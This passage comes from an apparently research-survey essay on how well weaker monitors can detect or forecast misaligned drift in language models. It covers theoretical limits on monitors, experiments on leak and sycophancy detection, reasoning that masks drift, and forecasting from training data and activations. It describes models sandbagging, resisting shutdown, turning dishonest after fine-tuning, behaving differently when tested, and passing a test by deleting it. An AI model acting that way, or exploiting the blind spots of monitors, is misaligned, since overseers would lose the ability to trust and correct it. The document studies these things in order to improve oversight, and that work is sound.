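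More evidence can help a monitor detect smaller changes. Xu proves that if a change in a model's behaviour shows up only as a small difference $\varepsilon$ between two distributions, detecting it reliably takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples from each. A difference of 0.1 takes about a hundred samples from each, and a difference of 0.01 takes about ten thousand. Repeating a measurement doesn't help if the two kinds of model behave identically today.

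### Three parts of a shortfall

The bound allows the monitor to use any rule at all for sorting what it sees, whereas a real monitor can use only some of them. Let $\mathcal H$ be the class of monitors under consideration, and let $\mathrm{TV}_{\mathcal H}$ be the largest difference $P_0(A)-P_1(A)$ over the sets $A$ that monitors in this class can pick out. The same proof shows that none of them can exceed $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\mathrm{TV}_{\mathcal H}$. The distance between a monitor's score and a perfect one then splits into three parts:

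$$1-\mathrm{BA} = \Big(\tfrac12-\tfrac12\mathrm{TV}\Big)+\tfrac12\big(\mathrm{TV}-\mathrm{TV}_{\mathcal H}\big)+\Big(\tfrac12+\tfrac12\mathrm{TV}_{\mathcal H}-\mathrm{BA}\Big).$$

Xu calls them the irreducible, knowledge and utilisation terms. For example, take a monitor with a balanced accuracy of 0.62, where TV is 0.8 and $\mathrm{TV}_{\mathcal H}$ is 0.5:

| Term | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
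| Irreducible | 0.5 − 0.8/2 | 0.10 |
| Knowledge | (0.8 − 0.5)/2 | 0.15 |
| Utilisation | 0.5 + 0.5/2 − 0.62 | 0.13 |
| Whole shortfall | 1 − 0.62 | 0.38 |

Only new evidence could remove the first 0.10. Some monitor of the same class could have achieved the last 0.13 of accuracy with the same evidence, so better instructions might recover it.

The meaning of the middle term depends on the choice of $\mathcal H$. Xu uses it for monitors that lack a particular piece of knowledge. If $\mathcal H$ instead contains every monitor that can finish its calculation within a fixed number of operations, the middle term equals what unlimited computing power would add. In the example, it would raise the best possible score from 75% to 90%. We can treat the capability gap similarly by letting $\mathcal H_g$ contain the rules that a monitor a distance $g$ behind the monitored model could find and apply.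 The middle term then measures what greater problem-solving skill would add.

In principle, a lack of computing power can account for almost the whole gap between guessing and a perfect score. As Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, a short seed fully determines the output of a pseudorandom generator, but no reasonably fast test can tell that output from true randomness by more than a negligible margin. Experiments are needed to find out whether training ever produces drift that is this hard to detect.

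The three claims about weaker monitors can now be stated in the same terms. The impossibility claim is that $\mathrm{TV}_{\mathcal H_g}$ is zero for every $g$ above zero, however informative the evidence is. The decay claim is that this quantity falls as $g$ grows. The other-limits claim is that the middle term stays small, and most of the shortfall comes from missing evidence or from monitors that don't use what they have.

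A developer can't calculate these terms directly for a real model, because nobody knows the two distributions. Xu avoided this problem by building test cases whose design determines the total variation distance.

### An experiment with a known limit

The test has 40 kinds of personal information, each with a pool of four interchangeable values. For each case, Xu's program draws two values from the same pool and randomly assigns one of them to the user, with equal odds. A clean transcript states the user's value, and a leaking one states the other. Each value is equally likely to appear in a clean transcript and a leaking one, so TV is 0 and no monitor can do better than guessing.

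To make some leaks visible, the program draws a fraction $\lambda$ of the leaked values from the wrong pool, which produces answers such as "your delivery address is O+". Clean transcripts never contain such a mismatch, so TV is exactly $\lambda$.

Nine language models served as monitors, ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. With $\lambda=0$ they all scored about 50%, which is the best possible score. With $\lambda=1$, a 20-line program that checked whether the value was on the list for its field scored 100%, but the models averaged 60.9%, and the best reached 70%. Several of the stronger models did particularly badly because they gave nearly the same verdict whatever they read.

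Xu found no sign that more capable models did better. The rank correlation between capability and performance was 0.15, where 1 would mean the two orderings matched perfectly. Chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong 71% of the time (p = 0.71). But with nine models, only a strong relationship would have shown up.

The models presumably all know that O+ is a blood group and not an address. Xu added an instruction to check whether the stated value was the right kind of thing for the field. Among the seven models tested with and without it, the mean score rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, closing 61% of the gap to 100%. In cases where no monitor could do better than guess, the instruction made no real difference (50.3% before and 49.2% after), as the theorem requires. This is good evidence that most of the shortfall came from models failing to use information they had. Xu can't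 explain the remaining 16.2 points and accepts that capability might account for them.

A control condition tested the effect of missing knowledge alone. The leaked value came from the correct pool but was always one particular member of it, chosen by Xu's program. Anyone who knew which member it was could have detected every leak, so TV was again 1, but the models averaged 49.8%. Greater intelligence would not have helped them, because the choice was arbitrary and a single transcript contains no hint of it. A monitor that had been told which member it was would need hardly any intelligence to detect the leaks. Forecasters may be in a similar position if a developer doesn't tell them what went into a training run.

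In another experiment, Xu varied the evidence and the instructions. Some monitors saw a second run of the same request, made after changing the other customer's data, and some saw the user's true record. Half the conditions included an explicit rule to compare the two values and block the transcript if they differed. Under this rule, monitors that saw only one transcript had to imagine the second run.

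| Evidence | Balanced accuracy without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| Two runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The user's true record (six models) | 68.2% | 100% |

Imagining the second run did not help. The imagined value matched the real one 1.2% of the time, mostly because the models repeated the value they had just read. Random guessing from the pool would have matched 25% of the time. So the monitors needed both the right evidence and a procedure for using it, and thinking harder about one transcript did not make up for lacking either.

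The comparison rule also has to cover the right part of the output. When monitors compared only the field the user had asked about, they caught 99.7% of leaks in that field but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the answer. When they compared everything, they caught 90.4% of those other leaks but also flagged 75.7% of clean transcripts. A monitor of values would face a similar trade-off. It may miss a growing interest in power if it checks only honesty, but developers will soon ignore it if it treats every change in behaviour as a warning.

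These results support only tentative conclusions. The main experiment tests data leaks rather than values, and the monitors classify finished transcripts instead of forecasting. The paper is one author's preprint, and its monitors are much less capable than current frontier models. Adding one sentence changed the scores so much that other wordings might too.

A smaller experiment on sycophancy is closer to the question of forecasting values. An honest program answers truthfully, while a sycophantic one agrees with the user. Xu kept only transcripts in which both would give the same answer, so monitors that read one transcript averaged 49.6%. The average rose to 83.9% when monitors also received a second run, in which the user took the opposite side, and a rule for comparing the two. But individual models ranged from 50% to 100%, and GPT-4o did worse with the rule (89%) than without it (99%).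 A developer would apparently have to test each monitor on each disposition before trusting it.

Xu also describes a small example in which a simple check again found a mistake that capable models had missed. Two frontier models reviewed all 40 kinds of case in an earlier version of the leak test and found nothing wrong. A simple count then showed that the leaked value was the larger, higher or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could have beaten chance without looking for leaks. Correcting this overturned three of Xu's findings.

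### Inputs that nobody has seen yet

In forecasting, some of the missing evidence doesn't exist yet. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses this problem in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), an essay on free will and whether an outside observer could ever predict a person's choices. He sets computing power aside as an obstacle, because the observer needs only a little more of it than the person has, and focuses on the information the observer can't get.

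Aaronson first asks which inputs a predictor should be allowed to see. For a human brain, these might include the signals from the eyes and ears and the levels of hormones in the blood. He calls a system input-monitorable if the predictor can receive a copy of all these inputs as they arrive. After studying the system for a while, the predictor has to give a function that takes any series of future inputs and returns a probability for each possible behaviour. It doesn't have to predict which inputs will come.

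By this standard, digital computers are predictable, since the predictor can copy the memory and run the copy. They stop being predictable if their behaviour depends on a stream of inputs the predictor can't see. Aaronson imagines an AI that uses the movements of a gerbil in a box to break ties between equally good options. He suggests treating the gerbil as part of the AI's environment, along with the questions people send it over the internet.

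A forecast of values therefore has two ingredients. If $x$ stands for a possible series of future inputs, then

$$P(\text{drift}) = \sum_x P(x)\,P(\text{drift}\mid x).$$

A monitor with a perfect copy of the model and plenty of processors can find $P(\text{drift}\mid x)$ for any input $x$ it tries. But neither the copy nor logical induction can provide information about $P(x)$, which depends on users, other AI systems and events in the world.

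Suppose there are 100 models, 50 of which will drift if they spend months debating with a manipulative user. Half of those 50 will meet such a user, and nothing today indicates which half. A perfect monitor identifies all 50 susceptible models and flags them. It catches all 25 that drift, but it clears only 50 of the 75 that don't, so its balanced accuracy is

$$\tfrac12\left(1+\tfrac{50}{75}\right)\approx 83\%.$$

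No monitor could do better, however capable. In practice, though, a more capable monitor might better guess what users will ask, so the limit can depend partly on skill.

The 25 false alarms in this example are still useful, because those models were susceptible and a developer could keep all 50 away from long debates with strangers. Developers who control the inputs need only the conditional forecast. Fine-tuning comes closest to giving them that control, so it suits tests such as Chen and colleagues' much better than open-ended use does.

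### A test that hides the change

A monitor can also miss a change because of how the model is tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) found a clear case of this in October 2026. Kaplan fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can reason in writing before it answers, on 6,000 medical questions. The share of subtly harmful answers in the training data ranged from none to all.

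One test of self-interest measured whether the model would turn down resources, access or influence its task didn't require. It had 30 questions, each worded six ways, and another language model classified the answers. Kaplan measured drift as the change in the share of aligned answers compared with a copy trained only on correct advice. Kaplan also tested the same fine-tuned models with their reasoning switched on and off. A third measurement tracked how far each model's internal activity had moved along a direction associated with power-seeking.

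| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift with reasoning on (points) | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Drift with reasoning off (points) | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Internal shift (% of the shift at 100% harmful) | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |

The model trained on 75% harmful answers looked the same as one trained on good advice when reasoning was on, but gave the aligned answer 30 points less often when reasoning was off. Imprecision doesn't explain the difference, because the test could reliably detect a drift of about 3 points with reasoning on. Kaplan also tested every model twice, and the two samples differed significantly in only 2 of 40 cases, about as often as chance would predict.

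Xu's bound shows how little a monitor could learn from the masked answers. If the monitor sees only whether one randomly chosen answer was aligned, the total variation distance (TV) is the difference between the two alignment rates. With reasoning on, TV is 0.012, which limits even a smarter monitor to a balanced accuracy of 51%. Turning reasoning off raises TV to 0.304 and the limit to 65%.

In a separate experiment on the same 75% model, just 256 tokens of reasoning masked most of the drift, lowering the measured drift from 21 points to 5, even though most of the reasoning was cut off early. The model didn't seem to be concealing bad intentions, since fewer than 2% of replies had misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer. Meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, may also have hidden some of the drift, though less than real reasoning did.

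Kaplan suggests that the fine-tuning, which contained no reasoning, may have changed mainly the model's direct answers. Reasoning may also restore the effect of the original safety training. Both could be true, and in either case the aligned answers are real as long as the model keeps reasoning. The danger is that an operator will later shorten or switch off the reasoning to save money.

Kaplan's instrument detects drift after it has happened, but masking would also spoil forecasts. If evaluators record outcomes with reasoning on, a monitor that correctly predicted the change at 75% will look wrong, and a monitor trained on those records would learn that this kind of data is safe. The measure everyone agrees on beforehand therefore has to specify the reasoning setting. Kaplan also reports that 100 harmful medical exchanges in the prompt didn't change the original model's self-interest, but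 tested this only with reasoning on, so masking may have hidden a change.

Reading the model's internal activity avoids the masking, but a monitor that treated every movement in the readings as a warning would raise many false alarms. Training on correct advice alone did not make the model's behaviour less aligned, yet it moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as the harmful answers then moved it further. Kaplan could interpret the readings only by comparing them with those of the model trained on correct advice.

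Kaplan argues that measuring drift doesn't require a judge more capable than the model, because the judge's errors cancel if they are the same before and after the change. This is mostly right, although for yes-or-no labels the errors can also shrink the measured change. Suppose a judge wrongly labels a share $\alpha$ of misaligned answers as aligned and a share $\beta$ of aligned answers as misaligned. If the true share of aligned answers changes by $\Delta$, the judge will report a change of

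$$(1-\alpha-\beta)\,\Delta.$$

Kaplan's classifier of medical advice, for example, caught 77% of known harmful answers and flagged none of the correct ones. It would measure a true increase of 40 percentage points in harmful advice as about 31, which is still easily enough to reveal the drift. Asking more questions can make up for some of the lost sensitivity.

The argument is weaker if a more capable model begins to misbehave in ways the judge can't recognise, because the judge's errors are then no longer the same before and after the change. Kaplan accepts that a judge will miss a change that falls entirely within its blind spots, and that a model that recognises tests and behaves differently during them can defeat any judge. The questions looked like tests, with an average rating of 6 out of 7, but those that looked most like tests showed no less drift than the others. Kaplan deliberately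 caused this drift in two small models that had no evident reason to hide it, so it is still unknown how well the method would work on a model that had one.

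## Forecasts made from the training data

A monitor that forecasts the effects of a training run from its data doesn't have to predict what future users will ask, so this should be one of the easier forecasts to make. However, models often learn more than what their training examples are about, which makes the forecast harder.

### Narrow data with broad effects

In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues reported emergent misalignment, in which models they had fine-tuned on insecure code also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes similar cases. Training on outdated bird names made a model behave as if it were living in the nineteenth century. Anthropic found that a business-skills dataset used to train Claude Opus 4.7 had made the deployed model more dishonest, although the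 data looked ordinary.

One explanation is that fine-tuning changes which character the model plays. A programmer who hands over insecure code without a warning is careless or malicious. If training on such code makes that character more likely, the model may also play it when someone asks for medical advice. If this explanation is right, the monitor's job is fairly simple, because it only has to recognise the character, not predict what the model will do in every situation. Researchers have proposed other explanations, and each implies a different way of predicting the effects of fine-tuning.

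### A benchmark for these forecasts

Chen and colleagues built AlignmentForecastBench, a test with more than 5,000 questions. Each asks whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset will make one kind of misbehaviour more common. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sycophancy, deception, power-seeking and resisting shutdown.

Ten of the datasets have a deliberate flaw. In one, the assistant makes unjustifiably confident financial predictions. In another, it pretends to be worse at coding than it is (sandbagging). GPT-4o wrote these answers, and GPT-5 then discarded any that lacked the flaw or that a safety reviewer would have flagged. Six datasets contain accurate answers on harmless subjects such as astronomy and law. The other sixteen are samples from two public collections of training conversations, Dolci and UltraChat. Chen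 and colleagues mixed flawed examples into ten of these sixteen, in proportions from 10% to 50%.

To decide whether a change is statistically significant, Chen and colleagues apply a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the 200 questions about each kind of misbehaviour. The test ranks the changes in the rate of misaligned answers by size and checks whether the increases outweigh the decreases, and they require $p<0.05$. With 200 questions, an average increase of only half a percentage point can pass this test. The average increase must therefore also exceed

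$$\tau = \mu + K\sigma,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the changes that the six harmless datasets caused in the same model. Chen and colleagues chose $K$ separately for each model, so that harmless training would pass no more than about 5% of the time.

Suppose harmless training raises a model's sycophancy by 0.2 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and $K$ is 2. The threshold is then 0.8 points. An increase from 3.0% to 3.6% wouldn't count, even if it was consistent across questions, but an increase from 3.0% to 5.0% would count if it also passed the Wilcoxon test.

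The final test pairs models and datasets that were both held out from the forecasting system's training. The twelve models available for training score between 9 and 23 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and coding. The five held-out models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, score between about 24 and 37. The held-out datasets are the six UltraChat samples, the sandbagging data, a set of sycophantic business advice and the harmless health answers. The test has 426 questions, and the correct answer to 95 of them is yes. Because the questions come from only 27 fine-tuning runs, the effective sample is smaller than 426.

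### Four signals

Chen and colleagues' best system, the decomposed forecaster, uses four numbers that are all available before the training run:

- $\alpha$ is how often this kind of misbehaviour increased in earlier training runs.
- $\gamma$ is a rating from 0 to 100 of how coherently the dataset pushes a model towards this kind of misbehaviour.
- $B$ is the dataset's highest $\gamma$ for any of the 16 kinds of misbehaviour.
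- $b$ is how often the model already picks the misaligned answer.

To find $\gamma$, GPT-5 first audits the dataset. It typically reads 100 to 200 of the 1,000 examples, searches for suspicious patterns and writes a report of up to 200 words. Gemini 2.5 Pro then gives the rating after reading the report, a few examples and a definition of the misbehaviour. The system averages five such ratings.

Reading many examples together can reveal a pattern that no single example shows. Any one answer in the business data might have passed as polite advice, but the auditor estimated that 98–100% of the answers agreed with whatever the user had assumed, and that 80–90% put a mild warning between two pieces of praise.

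A logistic regression, fitted to 2,336 earlier outcomes, turns the four numbers into a probability. Write $z$ for how many standard deviations a signal lies above its average in the training questions. The forecast is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}},\qquad s=-1.97+0.96z_\alpha-0.50z_\gamma+2.40z_B-0.19z_b.$$

If every signal is average, the forecast is 12%. For a kind of misbehaviour one standard deviation more common than average and a model with an average $b$, the forecast is 71% if the dataset is one standard deviation above average on both $\gamma$ and $B$, and 5% if it is one standard deviation below on both.

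The regression can't properly separate the effects of $\gamma$ and $B$, because $B$ is the largest of the dataset's $\gamma$ ratings and the two signals have a correlation of 0.97. The negative weight on $\gamma$ is therefore weak evidence that data promoting a misbehaviour makes it less likely. The forecasts are about as good without $\gamma$.

The correlation between $B$ and the number of misbehaviours that a dataset increased was 0.79. A dataset that pushes hard in one bad direction therefore tends to make several behaviours worse, as one would expect if values are coarse. But Chen and colleagues wrote many of the datasets around a single consistent flaw, and ordinary training data may be less consistent.

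### Capability was not enough

The decomposed forecaster had the highest AUROC of the methods tested:

| Forecaster | Evidence it used | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposed forecaster | The four signals | 0.801 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The four signals, in its prompt | 0.785 |
| Three frontier models | 100 training examples and results from weaker models | 0.72–0.76 |
| Table of past rates | $\alpha$ alone | 0.713 |
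| Inkling, fine-tuned on past outcomes | 100 training examples | 0.682 |
| 17 frontier models | 100 training examples | 0.48–0.65 |
| The monitored model itself | 100 training examples | 0.448 |

The system's Brier score was 0.134. Since 95 of the 426 answers were yes, always forecasting 22.3% would have scored 0.173, so the system reduced the error by about 23%, a modest improvement. Its balanced accuracy was 69.7%, which by Xu's bound requires a total variation distance of at least 0.39, so the data contains a fair amount of evidence about what will happen. The score depends heavily on which models and datasets are held out. Across 200 random splits, AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90.

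A large lead in capability is evidently not enough to forecast a model's behaviour well. The frontier models were more capable than the models they were forecasting, but many did little better than guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol had a balanced accuracy of 48.8% and Claude Fable 5 had 51.0%. Claude Opus 4.6, which is older than both, had the best AUROC.

Self-forecasting is the only case where the monitor and the monitored model are equally capable by construction, and it had the lowest score in the table. The held-out models are weaker than the frontier forecasters, so they may have done poorly because weaker models find the task harder, not because they lack private insight into how they would change.

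The table of past rates is a much simpler monitor. It contains 16 numbers, one for each kind of misbehaviour, and has no problem-solving ability. Yet its Brier score was 0.153, about 12% better than the constant forecast. This result makes the general form of the impossibility claim hard to maintain, at least for changes caused by fine-tuning. But the table can't distinguish between datasets, because it gives the same forecast for a given misbehaviour whatever the dataset. When Chen and colleagues compared only questions about the same misbehaviour, its AUROC was exactly 0.5.

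The system was better at telling dangerous datasets from safe ones when it used their contents. A version that used only $\alpha$ and $b$, and so ignored the contents, had an AUROC of 0.736 overall and 0.700 within a kind of misbehaviour. Adding $B$ raised these figures to 0.802 and 0.800.

The study doesn't show that a weak monitor can do this reading, because GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both much stronger than the monitored models. To find out how much their ability mattered, researchers would have to repeat the test with progressively weaker readers. The results do suggest that procedure matters a great deal, because GPT-5.6 Sol did badly when asked directly for a probability, even though it is a later and stronger model than GPT-5. Part of the difference arose because the logistic regression was fitted to past outcomes, which the prompted models didn't have. When Chen and colleagues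 gave GPT-5.6 Sol the four signals, it ranked the cases almost as well as the full system. Its probabilities were still poorly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.206, worse than the constant forecast.

Forecasts also improved with weak-model transfer, in which the forecaster sees how less capable models changed after fine-tuning on the same dataset. This raised the AUROC of three frontier models from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76, and most of the gain came from the first weaker model. The forecasters had better evidence but were no more capable, as we would expect if the other-limits claim is true. The drawback is that someone has to fine-tune the weaker models first.

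### How far the result might extend

Three of the decomposed forecaster's signals are the same for every monitored model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their system mostly estimates how hazardous a dataset is, with only a small correction for the model. It can therefore forecast a more capable model's behaviour without understanding that model, if capable models react to data much as weaker ones do. That assumption held well enough for a modest step up the capability index. The study does not establish whether it would hold for a model far more capable than those whose outcomes were used to train the forecaster.

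The result is also limited because the researchers used multiple-choice answers as a proxy for behavior in open conversation and switched off reasoning in models that allow it. Kaplan found much more drift with reasoning off than on, so some of the changes counted here might not appear when the same model reasons before answering.

Chen and colleagues also tried using the forecasts to clean up training data. With help from the forecasts, a classifier identified 244 of 1,000 UltraChat examples as harmful and removed them. All four models they tested gave fewer misaligned multiple-choice answers after fine-tuning on the remaining examples. But for GPT-4.1, deleting 244 examples at random worked even better, and in simulated conversations of up to 30 turns, filtering had no clear benefit over leaving the data alone. It seems that a monitor can sometimes tell that a dataset is risky without being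 able to find the examples responsible.

### Datasets built to surprise

Only dozens of examples of surprising training data were known, so Ye and colleagues automated the search for more. They looked for sets of about 150 questions and answers that read like ordinary training data but changed one of eight behaviours in Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model. The behaviours included threatening the user, recommending drunk driving and resisting shutdown. The search found 6,575 such datasets.

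The researchers then asked machine-learning researchers to guess the effects of 64 of these datasets, choosing from the eight behaviours for each guess. Excluding four people who failed an attention check left 168 guesses from 21 participants. Most datasets changed several behaviours, so a random guess would have been right half the time. The participants were right 63% of the time, compared with 86% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

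Base rates partly explain that 86%. When GPT-5.6 Sol didn't name the behaviour the search had aimed for, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets increased. A monitor that always gave this answer, without reading anything, would have beaten the human experts. If only the intended behaviour counts, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 57% of the time and the participants 21%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. So the model found real clues in the text, but larger models were not always better at this than smaller ones.

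The tasks differ, which probably explains why GPT-5.6 Sol did so well here and so badly on Chen and colleagues' benchmark. Ye and colleagues told it that each dataset changed at least one of the eight behaviours, and it had to identify which. On the benchmark, it had to judge whether a change would be large enough to count, and most were not. Recognising which way data will change a model's behaviour may be easier than judging whether the change will be large enough.

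These datasets also test how well small models predict larger ones. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned five other models on every dataset, and 72% of the datasets had the same kind of effect on all five. The figure for Qwen3-14B alone, which is about eight times as large as the original model, was 82%. A developer could therefore fine-tune a small, cheap model first and treat its behaviour as a warning about a larger one. This works less well for effects that the AI auditors missed, which is where a warning is most needed. Of the datasets whose effects the auditors had predicted, 84% affected all five models, compared with 53% of those that all three auditors had missed.

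Some datasets had different effects when the researchers trained the same model on them again. If chance events during training determine whether a behaviour changes, a monitor can forecast only the probability of a change, however carefully it reads the data.

### Traits that the text does not mention

Subliminal learning is a harder case for any monitor that relies on reading the training data. A teacher model with some trait writes data that never mentions the trait, and a student model trained on that data picks up the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues described this in 2025, in experiments where students acquired preferences for particular animals or trees from data such as lists of numbers.

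Neither a person nor a more intelligent reader could find anything about animals in such a list, because its meaning has nothing to do with the trait. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four datasets that gave models a liking for pandas, New York City, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. A keyword search detected nothing, and neither did GPT-4o when it judged the meaning of the text. This was almost inevitable, because people and language models had already removed every example that seemed related to the trait. Models trained on the remaining data still acquired the trait, so a developer can't assume that data screened in this way is safe.

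The evidence is in the data all the same. It lies in which answers the teacher was slightly more likely to write because it had the trait. One of the methods that Ye and colleagues used to build datasets makes this explicit. It gives a model a system prompt $s$ that describes a trait, and scores each answer $y$ to a question $x$ by

$$\log p(y\mid s,x)-\log p(y\mid x).$$

The score is positive if the trait makes the answer more likely, and the method keeps the answers with the highest scores.

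In principle, a monitor could use the same calculation to find the trait. Suppose the score averages only 0.01 over 1,000 answers, so that each answer is about 1% more likely from a model with the trait. No reader would notice a difference that small, but the scores add up to 10, which makes the whole dataset about $e^{10}$, or 22,000, times as likely from a model with the trait as from one without it. A simple program can do this sum if it has the right model's probabilities and somebody has guessed which trait to test for. More intelligence wouldn't enable a reader to do it without those probabilities.

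In Ye and colleagues' search, subliminal methods worked better when the target was a preference, such as favouring academic careers, than when it was a more open-ended behaviour. That is mildly reassuring, although researchers have also passed on misalignment through subliminal methods.

### Forecasts from the model's own activations

Wang and colleagues' own method runs the training data through the model that developers plan to train, without changing its weights. The model processes each training example, and the monitor records its activations at the last token. Let $h_i^{(l)}$ be these activations for example $i$ at layer $l$. The monitor averages them over $n$ examples,

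$$\bar h^{(l)}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n h_i^{(l)},$$

and then asks the untrained model test questions, such as which animal it likes best. While the model answers, the monitor adds a multiple $c$ of the average to its activations $a^{(l)}$:

$$\tilde a^{(l)}=a^{(l)}+c\,\bar h^{(l)}.$$

If the model now names pandas more often, the forecast is that training on the data will have the same effect.

Some direct evidence suggests that the activations contain the trait. Wang and colleagues estimated which word the model would predict if it had to choose at each layer. As the model processed more of each example, the name "New York" became more likely with the data that favoured the city than with ordinary data, even though the text didn't obviously refer to it.

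The method is cheap. It took between 10% and 27% of the processor time that fine-tuning took in the four cases measured, so it typically saved about 80% of the cost. Its accuracy was much less consistent. These are the results for Qwen3-14B, as the share of answers that named the favoured item:

| Data favouring | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
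| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom were good. The one for Reagan had the right direction but badly underestimated the change, and the one for New York was wrong altogether. Fine-tuning on ordinary comparison data also reduced the preference for New York, to 0.8%, so most of the fall seems to have come from fine-tuning in general and not from this dataset. A forecast based only on the data's content will miss such effects. Chen and colleagues address the same problem with a threshold based on measurements of what harmless training does to each model.

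A more basic problem is the choice of $c$. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and took the best result as their forecast. A monitor making a real forecast has no outcome to compare against, so it couldn't choose $c$ this way. The choice makes a large difference. In one test on the Reagan data with four training examples, the forecast was 15.6% with $c=1$, 17.6% with $c=2$, and 0% with $c=3$, because by then the model had started to produce nonsense. The method therefore offers some evidence about the direction of a change but little about its size.

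The method also did not distinguish secure from insecure code. Qwen3-14B gave unsafe responses 40.75% of the time before training. The method forecast rates of 45.05% after training on secure code and 44.85% after training on insecure code, and the actual rates were 47.85% and 45.40%. Because secure code led to slightly more unsafe responses than insecure code, this was a weak test of whether the method can predict emergent misalignment.

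Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, allow a more targeted forecast. The monitor measures how far the dataset's answers lie along the vector $v$ for a trait such as sycophancy, and compares them with the answers the model would have given to the same questions. If $h_i$ and $h_i'$ are the model's activations for the dataset's answer and for its own, the average difference is

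$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{(h_i-h_i')\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

A large positive value suggests that training will strengthen the trait. The comparison matters because a dataset full of flattery won't change a model much if the model already flatters just as often. The main weakness is that somebody must think of the trait beforehand. For example, vectors for evil, sycophancy and humour would have given no reason to expect a nineteenth-century persona.

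Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, avoid having to choose the traits in advance by using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to break a model's activations down into many separate features, most of which are inactive at any moment. Features that often occur together form a cluster, which ideally corresponds to a concept such as refusing a request. Using the pairs of preferred and rejected answers for a DPO stage, the researchers calculated how much more often each concept's features appeared in the preferred answers. For example, if refusal features appear in 10% of the preferred answers and 30% of the rejected ones, the model should learn to refuse less.

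The researchers made these forecasts for Llama-3.1-8B and the Dolci preference data, trained the model, and compared its answers before and after. The forecasts accounted for 90% of the variation in how much different concepts changed ($R^2=0.9$). Forecasts for particular kinds of prompt were less accurate, at 58%, possibly because some kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data. The analysis also showed that Dolci, a widely used public dataset, contained examples that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. The model scored worse on a safety test after training on it.

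This result is better than Wang and colleagues', and it didn't depend on a monitor understanding each answer. But it comes from a single small model, and the researchers checked the forecasts using prompts from the training data. They also measured both the forecast and the outcome with the same features, so any change from training that those features don't capture would be missing from both.

### Estimating the effect of one training step

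With access to the weights, a monitor can also calculate what a single training example will do. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain a method called TracIn that is based on this calculation. Let $L(z,w)$ be the model's error on example $z$ when its weights are $w$. If the model takes one training step of size $\eta$ on example $z$, its error on some other example $z'$ changes by approximately

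$$-\eta\,\nabla L(z',w)\cdot\nabla L(z,w).$$

$\nabla L$ is the direction in which the error rises fastest. If $z'$ is a harmful answer and the dot product of the two gradients is positive, the training step makes that answer more likely. The monitor can calculate this without understanding either example.

Researchers mostly use TracIn after training to find out which examples caused a behaviour. But one of Ye and colleagues' search methods used a similar estimate before training. It trained a language model to write data, rewarding the model for each example's calculated effect over one training step, and the resulting datasets changed the targeted behaviours. So the estimate must have some predictive value, at least for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 150 examples.

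Longer training runs are harder to forecast because the directions change at every step, so estimates made at the start become less accurate. Barez and colleagues warn that errors in this kind of method accumulate over training, that the order of the data can affect the outcome, and that the calculation takes a great deal of computing power for frontier models. A more capable monitor would still face these problems, because they come from chance and limited computing power.

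### The same data, two different outcomes

A monitor with access to a full dataset can still be unable to forecast its effect without information about the model's earlier training. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), researchers put some models through an earlier stage of training, which they call formation. They then fine-tuned models with and without this stage on the same 1,000 question-and-answer pairs, all of which displayed one behaviour. Both groups learned that behaviour, but only the models that had gone through formation also began to show a second behaviour that the researchers hadn't targeted.

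Before this fine-tuning, both groups showed the two behaviours at or near 0% of the time. A monitor that had read the 1,000 pairs and tested every model's behaviour would have had almost the same evidence about both groups. Chen and colleagues' forecaster would have given them nearly identical probabilities, because the only signal it uses that differs between models is each model's current rate of misbehaviour. To tell the groups apart, a monitor would need records of the earlier training or some way to detect its effects inside the model.

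## Forecasts made by running the monitored model

Once training has finished, a monitor can run the model on situations like those the model will meet in use and count how often it misbehaves, instead of working out what the training data will do to it. The monitored model supplies the problem-solving ability that the monitor lacks. For example, a monitor that could not pass a difficult programming test can still detect that the model passed by deleting the test.

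### Simulating a release

Many safety tests use prompts that somebody wrote or selected because they were likely to cause trouble. Such tests give little idea of how often a model will misbehave with ordinary users. At OpenAI, Williams and colleagues used real conversations to estimate this. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after one of the user's messages.
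2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, and use the share of bad replies as the forecast.
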